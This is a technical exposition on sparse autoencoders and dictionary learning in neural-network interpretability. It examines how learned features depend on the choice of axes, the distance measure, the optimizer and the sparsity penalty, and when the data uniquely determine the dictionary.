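# Basis dependence of sparse dictionary features in neural network interpretability

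## Activations, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work through the computations inside them. Anyone who runs a network can read every number it computes, but the numbers have no labels, and the rules that produce them were learned in training. One common way to interpret these numbers is dictionary learning. Researchers look for a set of directions such that each internal state of the network is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them, then try to work out what each direction represents. For language models, the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internal states of the first. The directions it finds, together with the inputs on which they are active, are called features. Researchers use features to explain a network's outputs and to change its behaviour. Both uses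 depend on how much the features reflect the network and how much they reflect the procedure that found them.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for every token. This list is the layer's activation vector at that position, and it is a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers often collect activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also commonly collect them from the hidden layer of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that multiplies the vector by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately.

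Writing a point as a list of numbers requires a basis, a set of directions in which every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. A place three miles east and four miles north of a town has coordinates (3, 4) in the basis "east, north" and generally has different coordinates in another basis. In the neuron basis, which has one direction per neuron, an activation vector's coordinates are the activities of the individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something in the architecture sets its directions apart, and they reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis. The entry-by-entry function of an MLP sets directions apart in this way, while the residual stream has no such operation.

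Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons do stand for one thing, such as the curve detectors that Elhage and colleagues point to in the image classifier InceptionV1. But another neuron in the same classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells us little about the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition of polysemanticity. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on it must change the behaviour associated with each.

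### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents properties of its input, or features, as directions in activation space, that there are more of these directions than dimensions, and that only a few features are present in any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this as inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Some neurons are polysemantic because, with more features than neurons, they have to respond to several features.

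A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with d. The space can therefore hold more than d separate features, though they interfere with each other. When one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction also picks up a little of it.

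*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each carries one feature whose strength is never negative. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the readings along the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns these into t, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error when only one is active at a time. But if all three are active with equal strength, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one in which nothing is active. The arrangement works only to the extent that features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity is part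 of the hypothesis.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks to pass five synthetic features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it stored all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

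Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they first appear, because neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together and each call for a different next token. Superposition is impossible in this network. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Every neuron would also look polysemantic if the features were at right angles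 to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Neither case undermines the more modest working assumption that directions other than the neuron axes may be better units of description.

### The sparse autoencoder

A dictionary is a set of directions from which activation vectors are rebuilt as weighted sums, usually with more directions than the space has dimensions. Each direction is an atom. The list of weights on the atoms for one input, most of them zero, is the sparse code of that input. With m atoms d₁, …, dₘ and weights z₁, …, zₘ, the claim is that

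x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b′

where x is the activation vector and b′ is a constant vector, the same for every input. When the atoms outnumber the dimensions and span the space, infinitely many sets of weights give the same sum, so the equation alone settles nothing. The demand that most weights be zero is what narrows the choice. Even with known atoms, finding the sparsest weights is NP-hard in its exact form, which means that no efficient general method is known, and in a trained network the atoms are unknown as well.

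Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work of the 1990s in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers decomposed natural images in this way and compared the resulting patterns with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a language model in 2023, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Both used an SAE, which has two parts. The encoder computes the sparse code z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x′ of the original vector:

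z = s(Wx + b)

x′ = Dz + b′

The matrix W has one row per atom and b is a list of offsets. The function s sets most of the entries to zero. The columns of D are the atoms. (Some versions subtract b′ from x before encoding. That amounts to a different choice of b.) Training starts from random weights and adjusts W, b, D and b′ over a large sample of activation vectors so as to lower a loss, which in the original recipe is

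‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses to balance sparsity against reconstruction error. Penalizing the number of nonzero weights would target sparsity more directly, but that number does not change when a weight changes slightly, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot use it.

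Conventional dictionary learning runs a separate search for each vector's weights. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and one simple function, which takes little enough compute to run on billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues also preferred it because a stronger search might find structure in the activations that the network itself cannot use.

SAEs differ mainly in the function s and in how they enforce sparsity.

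- The ReLU version sets negative entries of Wx + b to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to keep most entries there.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest entries for each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, passes an entry unchanged if it exceeds a threshold that training sets for that atom, and otherwise returns zero.

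Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 0.4, −1.0 and 2.0 for four atoms. ReLU gives 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 2.0. TopK with k = 2 gives 3.0, 0, 0 and 2.0, and so does JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1. If another input produced three values above 1, JumpReLU would keep all three, while TopK would still keep two. Researchers moved away from the L1 penalty mainly because it causes shrinkage. The penalty favors smaller weights even when the right atoms are already active, so the SAE learns to make them too small. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK as single steps of the same sparse-coding procedure under different penalties.

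Here, a feature is an atom together with the inputs on which its weight is not zero, and a learned feature is one that a particular training run produced. Papers often use "feature" more loosely, both for the directions that the network supposedly has and for those that the SAE returns. Shi and colleagues instead call the entries of the sparse code "latents", because it still has to be shown whether they match anything in the network.

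The researcher also chooses the number of atoms. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms and studied one of 4,096 most closely. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Because the researcher sets the size, a dictionary of 16 million atoms is no evidence that GPT-4 has 16 million features.

### Explained variance

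The usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs its input is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x′‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector, and the denominator is the error of an SAE that always returns x̄. Gao and colleagues use the same baseline for their reconstruction errors. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means no better than returning the mean, and 0.9 means that a tenth of the variation is not reconstructed.

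Explained variance measures how well the sum x′ matches the activation, not whether the terms of the sum are the right ones, so a useless dictionary can still score highly. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has an unlimited number of atoms spread densely through the space. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly from a single active atom, but its dictionary would have no structure. Explained variance also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and Shi and colleagues review cases in which such a direction has little effect on what the network does.

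### When two dictionaries count as the same

Some differences between dictionaries are of no interest, and any comparison has to set them aside first. Take a plane and two atoms of length 1, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An input with weights 2 and 5 has the activation vector

2 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

If another dictionary lists the same atoms in the opposite order, the weights become 5 and 2 and the sum is still (5, 4). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the columns is arbitrary. Atom 371 in one SAE has no special relation to atom 371 in another.

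If we double d₂ to (1.2, 1.6) and halve its weight to 2.5, their product is still (3, 4) and the sum is still (5, 4). The second atom is active on the same inputs as before and contributes the same vector to each.

The L1 penalty changes when an atom is stretched and its weight shrunk to match. With weights of 2 and 5, the penalty is 7λ. Doubling the length of the second atom halves its weight to 2.5 and lowers the penalty to 4.5λ. An SAE could therefore reduce the penalty indefinitely by stretching its atoms, without making any weight zero. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every atom's length at 1. TopK needs a similar convention because it keeps the k largest weights, and stretching one atom could change which weights those are.

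Reversing d₂ to (−0.6, −0.8) and changing its weight to −5 also leaves the sum unchanged. In classical sparse coding, where weights may be negative, this sign change is harmless. The three SAEs above do not normally allow it. ReLU removes negative weights, and TopK implementations commonly add a ReLU for the same purpose. Two SAE atoms that point in opposite directions are therefore different atoms, active on different inputs.

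Let P be a matrix that reorders the atoms and S a diagonal matrix of nonzero scaling factors. If the entries of z cannot be negative, the scaling factors must be positive. The dictionary DPS with the code S⁻¹Pᵀz gives the same reconstruction as D with z, for every input. Two dictionaries count as equal when they differ only by such a reordering and rescaling.

Other differences between dictionaries affect interpretation. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) also produce the vector (5, 4), with weights 5 and 4. But for an input with activation vector (3, 4), on which only d₂ was active, the original dictionary needs one atom and the new one needs two. An interpreter who collects the inputs that activate each atom would therefore get different groups from the two dictionaries, and would presumably name them differently. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions rule out every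 alternative of this kind, leaving only the harmless changes.

Elhage and colleagues had an intuition that real features pass this test. They wrote that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features, even though both pairs of directions span the same plane. Their preferred working definition requires repeatability, since it defines a feature as a property of the input that any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Bricken and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

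Suppose two researchers each collect activation vectors from the same layer of the same network and train an SAE on them. They then reorder and rescale their atoms so that the two dictionaries agree as closely as possible. If they now have the same features, a claim such as "this layer has a feature for legal language" describes the activations, and anyone can check it. Otherwise, anyone making the claim also has to specify which SAE they used.

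## Three ways in which features can depend on a basis

The two researchers could end up with different features for three reasons, and "depend on the basis" can refer to any of them. They may have written the activation vectors in different axes, although rotating the axes leaves the SAE loss unchanged. They may have measured distance differently, so that an error in some direction counts for more in one SAE than in the other, which generally changes the features. Or they may have used the same axes and the same measure of distance and still arrived at different dictionaries, because more than one dictionary fits the activations. Which dictionary has the lowest loss depends largely on how often features occur together.

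### Axes

Suppose for a moment that nothing requires the weights to be sparse, and leave out the constant b′. Then for any invertible matrix R with one row and one column per atom,

x = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR with the code R⁻¹z reconstructs every activation vector exactly as well as D with z. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights 5 and 4 give the vector (5, 4). If the columns of R are (1, 0) and (1, 1), these become the new atoms, and weights 1 and 4 give the same vector. Reconstruction error therefore cannot be used to choose between sets of directions that span the same space. The ancestral populations in admixture models are ambiguous for the same reason.

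Sparsity removes most of this freedom. If an input activates only one atom, multiplying its code by R⁻¹ gives a multiple of one column of R⁻¹. If the new code must also have only one nonzero weight, whichever atom was active, then every column of R⁻¹ must have only one nonzero entry, so R can only reorder and rescale the atoms. Real inputs activate many atoms at once, and uniqueness theorems give conditions on how varied their codes must be for the same conclusion to hold.

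Rotating the axes in which the activations are written is a different operation, because the atoms turn together with the data. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves all lengths and angles. Replace x by Qx, W by WQᵀ, D by QD and b′ by Qb′, and leave b as it is. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the encoder computes

s(WQᵀQx + b) = s(Wx + b) = z

which is the same code as before. The decoder returns QDz + Qb′ = Qx′, and the error ‖Qx − Qx′‖² equals ‖x − x′‖². The L1 penalty depends only on the code, so it does not change either. Every SAE for the original activations thus has a counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same loss and with features that are active on the same inputs. This holds even for activations from an MLP layer, where the neurons are special to the network. The function s does act on each entry separately, but those entries belong to atoms and not to neurons.

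Whether training finds the counterpart depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly opposite to the gradient, and the gradient rotates with the weights. If two runs start from rotated copies of the same weights and use the same data in the same order, their weights remain rotated copies of each other, apart from rounding errors.

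Adam, a widely used optimizer for SAEs and language models, depends on the choice of axes. It divides the step in each coordinate by the recent size of the gradient in that coordinate. Suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (4, 1). Gradient descent moves four times as far in the first coordinate as in the second, while Adam's first step moves equally far in both. If we rotate the axes until one of them lies along the gradient, Adam's first step is parallel to the gradient, so Adam starts in a different direction on the same loss surface. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes this dependence to the squaring of gradients, since squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Only rotations that reorder coordinates or flip their signs leave Adam's path unchanged.

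Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56 percent. Rotating activations before training an SAE is closer to the problem in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), which studies rotations of a network's input data. These rotations also leave gradient descent unaffected, but they affect Adam-type optimizers unless the coordinates in which those optimizers work are suitably changed.

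The size of the effect varies in practice. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after its parameter space was randomly rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports a similar drop in performance for transformers but hardly any for ResNet-50, an image classifier. These experiments make it likely that the axes have some influence on which dictionary an SAE learns, but they don't show how much, because none of them involved an SAE. One could measure this by training one SAE on x and another on Qx, starting the second from a rotated copy of the first's initial weights, and checking whether the resulting dictionaries differ more than those from two ordinary seeds.

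### Neurons and privileged bases

Whether the axes matter to the network itself is an older question, because much early interpretability work took single neurons as its units. Researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions in activation space, using a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The images that scored highest along a random direction seemed to share a meaning just as often as those for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole and that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting it.

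*Network Dissection* (2017) counted the concepts that neurons detect instead of judging them by eye. For each of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the method marks the image regions where the neuron's activity is in its top 0.5 percent. It then compares those regions with the regions people have labeled with each of 1,197 concepts, such as colors, materials and objects. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the area the two regions share is more than 4 percent of the area they cover together. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could undo it and classify every image as before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*,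 also conclude that rotation can destroy interpretability without making classification worse.

The count is the better evidence, because people can find a common theme in many small sets of similar images, and Szegedy's test had no threshold that a direction could fail. Szegedy and colleagues noted that looking at the top images does not explain what happens on other inputs. *Network Dissection* can only find concepts that are in its labeled collection, but this limit applies equally to neurons and rotated directions, so it cannot easily explain such a large difference between them.

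AlexNet's neurons have a privileged basis in the sense of *Toy Models of Superposition*, because the network applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. The residual stream of a transformer should not have one. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes this symmetry and notes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent preserves it but Adam does not. *ARO* (2026) shows that the symmetry is exact for transformers with RMSNorm, because RMSNorm, which divides each activation vector by its typical entry size, commutes with rotations.

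In practice, the axes of the residual stream stand out. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features pointed in random directions relative to the axes, the entries of an activation vector would look like draws from a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

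Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding errors. LayerNorm, the standard normalization step, depends slightly on the axes, but the heavy tails remained when they replaced it with a version that does not. Rounding errors might also depend on the axes, but rotating all the weights of a finished model barely changed its loss. In a further experiment, each layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own fixed random rotation. This model trained as well as the original, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so transformers do not need the privileged basis to work. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates separately, but they did not rule out a contribution from some other mechanism.

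More recent work suggests that axes can be privileged to different degrees. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds privileged axes in the residual stream of language models, but the effect is weaker than in vision networks or in human sensory cortex. It also points out that an axis can be privileged without being easy to interpret. The polysemantic neurons of MLP layers are an example. Adam may not fully explain privileged axes, at least outside the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that they emerge from the constraints of hard tasks, which would help explain why single units in artificial networks and in brains can respond alike.

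All of this is consistent with the symmetry of the SAE loss. If a network's features lie along the axes, the activation vectors will be unevenly distributed around those axes, and an SAE can learn this pattern from the data. After a rotation, it can find the same pattern in its new position. The large coordinates affect an SAE differently, because they can dominate the reconstruction error.

### Distance

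Squared error treats a deviation of one unit as equally bad in every direction. Whether that is reasonable depends on the units, and stretching a single axis can change which atoms are active. Take a TopK SAE with k = 1, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input with activation vector (3, 2). Keeping the first atom loses the 2, for a squared error of 4, while keeping the second loses the 3, for an error of 9, so the first atom is better. Now double the second coordinate, giving (3, 4). Keeping the first atom now leaves an error of 16 and keeping the second still leaves 9, so the second atom is better. Yet the network still computes the same function if the next layer halves the second coordinate before using it.

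Stretching also affects the L1 penalty, even when reconstruction is perfect. If we double the second coordinate, the atom (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 1.6), which has a length of about 1.71. If we rescale the atom to length 1, we must multiply its weight by 1.71 to keep the reconstruction the same, so its contribution to the penalty grows by that factor. The contribution of an atom along the first axis doesn't change. Minimizing the penalty will therefore tend to select different atoms after the stretch.

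Whitening is a standard way to choose the units. It computes

x̃ = Λ^(−1/2)Eᵀ(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation vector, the columns of E are the principal components (directions at right angles along which the activations are uncorrelated), and Λ is a diagonal matrix with the variance along each of them. The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction. If someone had stretched or sheared the original activations by any invertible matrix, whitening would give the same result up to an orthogonal matrix, because two linear versions of the same data that both have variance 1 in every direction can differ in no other way. Since such a matrix leaves the SAE loss unchanged, the best dictionary for an SAE trained entirely on whitened activations would not depend on the original units. The price is a new convention. A direction in which the activations hardly vary, perhaps only because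 of noise, now counts as much as any other.

Classical work on sparse coding routinely whitened its data. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whether whitening also helps language-model SAEs. They first simulated two sparse signals mixed by a random matrix in two dimensions and scored about a million candidate pairs of atoms. Without whitening, the pairs that gave the sparsest codes were often not the pairs closest to the true directions. After whitening, the sparsest and closest pairs largely coincided. The simulation has only as many atoms as dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

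They then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on a middle layer of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. Besides explained variance, the table gives three scores from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how accurately one can answer a yes-or-no question about the input from the weight on a single atom. The other two tests switch off 20 atoms at a time. Spurious correlation removal checks whether this stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the atoms for one class makes only that class harder to recognize.

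| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and slightly lowered explained variance. On the last two tests, only the ReLU SAEs improved, and the TopK differences are not statistically significant. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372 percent increase for the ReLU SAEs on the last test, but the starting score was close to zero. The whitened ReLU SAEs still score below the ordinary TopK SAEs on both of these tests.

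It is less clear that these gains come from a different measure of distance. In this experiment the SAE encodes whitened activations, but its output is converted back to the original units before the error is computed, so a large coordinate weighs as heavily in the reconstruction term as it did without whitening. Whitening instead changes how strongly the penalty affects each atom and the path that training takes. This might partly explain why TopK SAEs, which have no penalty, gained less. Sarawatula and Klindt offer another explanation, that a fixed number of active atoms forces the SAE to discard weak but informative weights. Their scores also rate each dictionary separately, so they do not measure how many atoms the whitened and unwhitened dictionaries share.

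Whitening inside the network can make single neurons harder to interpret. *Network Dissection* found far fewer concept detectors in a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity during training. The paper offers the intuition that this rescaling partly whitens the activations and makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Such rotation would be a problem for interpreting single neurons, but it is not a reason to avoid whitening for an SAE, whose loss does not depend on where the axes point.

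### Dictionaries

Even with axes and distance fixed, sparsity has to select one dictionary from many, and it does not always select the one we would expect. Suppose a plane contains two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning both by 45 degrees gives the alternative directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. For simplicity, let weights be negative where necessary. (An SAE would need an additional atom for each reversed direction, at the same L1 cost.)

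If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the original basis describes the input with a single weight of 1. The turned basis needs two weights of size 0.71, which raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. If both features are active with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1). The original basis then needs two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, while the turned basis needs only one weight of 1.41. Let q be the share of inputs with both features, among the inputs that have at least one. The average penalty is 1 + q in the original basis and 1.41 in the turned basis, so the turned basis has the lower penalty once q exceeds about 0.41. If the two features always occur together, an SAE that minimizes this penalty will learn the composed direction (0.71, 0.71) and neither of the original two.

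An SAE with spare atoms can keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) for inputs with one feature and add (0.71, 0.71) for inputs with both. This lowers the average penalty below 1 + q, however rarely the two features occur together. The size of the dictionary therefore influences which features appear in it.

Sometimes no basis is better than any other. Suppose the two weights are independent draws from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and equal variance. The distribution of activation vectors is then the same after any rotation, so the data contain no information about which pair of perpendicular directions generated them. With standard deviation 1, the average L1 penalty is about 1.60 for every such pair. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1 instead, the average penalty is 3.19 along the original axes and 3.57 after a turn of 45 degrees, so minimizing it does select a basis. That basis consists of the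 principal components, which the unequal variances are enough to determine, and whitening would remove the preference.

SAEs trained on toy data can also learn composed directions. One experiment used two groups of two features, like two shapes and two colors. Every input had exactly one feature from each group, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A small ReLU network learned to pass the four features through two hidden dimensions, and stored each group as a pair of opposite directions, at right angles to the other pair. SAEs trained on these two-dimensional activations mostly learned the diagonals, each of which stands for one shape combined with one color. Adding a loss term that penalized similar atoms did not prevent this.

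The experimenters considered this a failure because they knew which four features they had put in. Critics replied that the diagonals were the natural description of the data, and that an SAE could not be expected to recover a choice of basis that was not in its training data. The L1 penalty explains the result better than the argument that the diagonals are the principal components, which cannot be right because the toy model's activations have the same variance in every direction and whitening would change nothing. Which side is right about the natural basis depends on the version of the experiment.

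In one version, the shape and the color always had equal strength, so every activation vector lay on a diagonal. Four composed features that occur one at a time would produce the same data. The critics are right about this version, because no method could distinguish the two descriptions using only the activations, and the composed one is sparser.

In another version, the two strengths were independent, and the activation vectors filled a square with its sides parallel to the original directions. The original basis can be identified from these data because the coordinates are statistically independent along the original directions and dependent along the diagonals. The L1 penalty does not use this difference. The average penalty is 1 for the original directions and √2 · 2/3, or about 0.94, for the diagonals, even though both descriptions normally need two active atoms. An SAE that learns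 the diagonals has therefore minimized its loss correctly but missed the original basis.

In other runs of the experiment, some inputs contained only a shape or only a color. By the same calculation, the original directions have the lower L1 penalty once such inputs make up more than about 22 percent of the data. When they made up 75 percent, the SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. The L1 penalty cannot explain those failures. Training probably got stuck in a solution that small changes to the weights could not improve.

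## When sparse data determine the dictionary

When shape and color varied independently in the toy experiment, the activation vectors filled a square. Any two non-parallel directions can describe every point in the square with two weights, so a method that only counts active atoms could not identify the original pair. With more dimensions and fewer active atoms, counting can be enough to identify the original directions, and several theorems give conditions under which it is.

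Some theorems assume the dictionary is known and establish when each activation vector has only one sparse code. This is the subject of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Other theorems cover the case that applies to an SAE, where both the dictionary and the codes are unknown. The data must meet much stronger conditions to determine both.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

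d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

The middle atom, d₂, is the sum of the outer two, d₁ and d₃, so the point (0.5, 0.87) can be coded as either d₂ or d₁ + d₃. Only the first code is valid if a code may have one nonzero weight (k = 1), but both are valid if it may have two (k = 2). An L1 penalty would favor d₂ alone, because its weights sum to 1 instead of 2. Other points in the plane also have more than one valid code when k = 2. For example, d₁ + d₂ is the same point as 2d₁ + d₃.

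The spark condition rules out such cases by requiring that no two different codes with at most k nonzero weights give the same vector. If two did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of up to 2k atoms is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, must exceed 2k. In the example the spark is 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

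More than d vectors in d dimensions are always dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the condition only if 2k is at most d. When it is, randomly drawn atoms satisfy the condition with probability 1. Recovering the codes requires somewhat more dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite the standard requirement that d be at least c·k·log(m/k), where m is the number of atoms and c is a constant. So d must grow with the number of active atoms, but only slowly with the size of the dictionary.

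A trained dictionary is not random, and its spark is infeasible to check directly because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with k = 40 has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms, is much easier to compute. By a standard result, codes are unique if k is less than (1 + 1/coherence)/2. The three atoms in the example have a coherence of 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.5, so this test also guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. For large dictionaries, the test is too strict to be useful. Any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the test cannot guarantee unique codes beyond k = 15.

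The spark condition also has a weakness of its own, because it allows two codes to give almost the same vector. Two atoms one degree apart satisfy it for k = 1, but at weight 1 they give vectors only 0.017 apart, and a small reconstruction error is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property excludes this. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse code z, so that a vector is never much shorter or longer than its code. To compare two codes with k active atoms each, the property has to hold for codes with 2k. If both then reconstruct the same activation vector with an error of at most ε, they can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). In the example, δ is 0.5 for any two of the atoms. For all three it reaches 1, because d₁ − d₂ + d₃ = 0. Like the spark, this property involves too many combinations of atoms to check in a large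 dictionary.

### A unique dictionary

Results on natural images partly motivated the study of unknown dictionaries. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) notes that different algorithms, trained on different collections of these images, learn similar atoms. The atoms are Gabor patterns, which look like small patches of stripes that fade at the edges. This similarity suggests that the data determine the atoms.

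If every input activated exactly one of a dictionary's m atoms, the activation vectors would lie on m lines through the origin, one per atom. Any other dictionary of m atoms that reconstructs these vectors exactly with one active atom per input must have an atom on each line, so it can differ from the first only in the order and scale of its atoms.

When each input has two active atoms, its vector lies in the plane spanned by those atoms. Suppose enough vectors lie in each plane that any other dictionary must also have two atoms there. If the original atoms satisfy the spark condition, the plane spanned by d₁ and d₂ and the plane spanned by d₁ and d₃ share only the line through d₁, so the other dictionary must also have an atom on that line. Hillar and Sommer extend this argument to any number k of active atoms.

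A code's support is the set of atoms active in it, and there are C(m, k) ways to choose a support of k atoms from m. If k·C(m, k) inputs share a support in the original dictionary, at least k of them must also share a support in any other dictionary of m atoms, since that dictionary has only C(m, k) possible supports. If their weights are varied enough, these k inputs determine the k-dimensional subspace that contains them. A total of k·C(m, k)² inputs is therefore enough to repeat this for every original support.

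Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt Hillar and Sommer's theorem to SAEs. For any m and k, there is a witness set of k·C(m, k)² codes, each with at most k nonzero weights, with the following property. If two dictionaries of m atoms satisfy the spark condition, one generates activation vectors from the witness set, and the other reconstructs these vectors exactly with at most k active atoms per vector, then the two dictionaries and their codes are the same up to reordering and rescaling. The original theorem is stronger because it requires only one of the dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition.

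Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 active atoms per input. They matched learned atoms to true ones and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE scored 0.63. The witness set for these settings has 3 · C(16, 3)² = 3 · 560² = 940,800 codes, but the experiment used 50,000 inputs.

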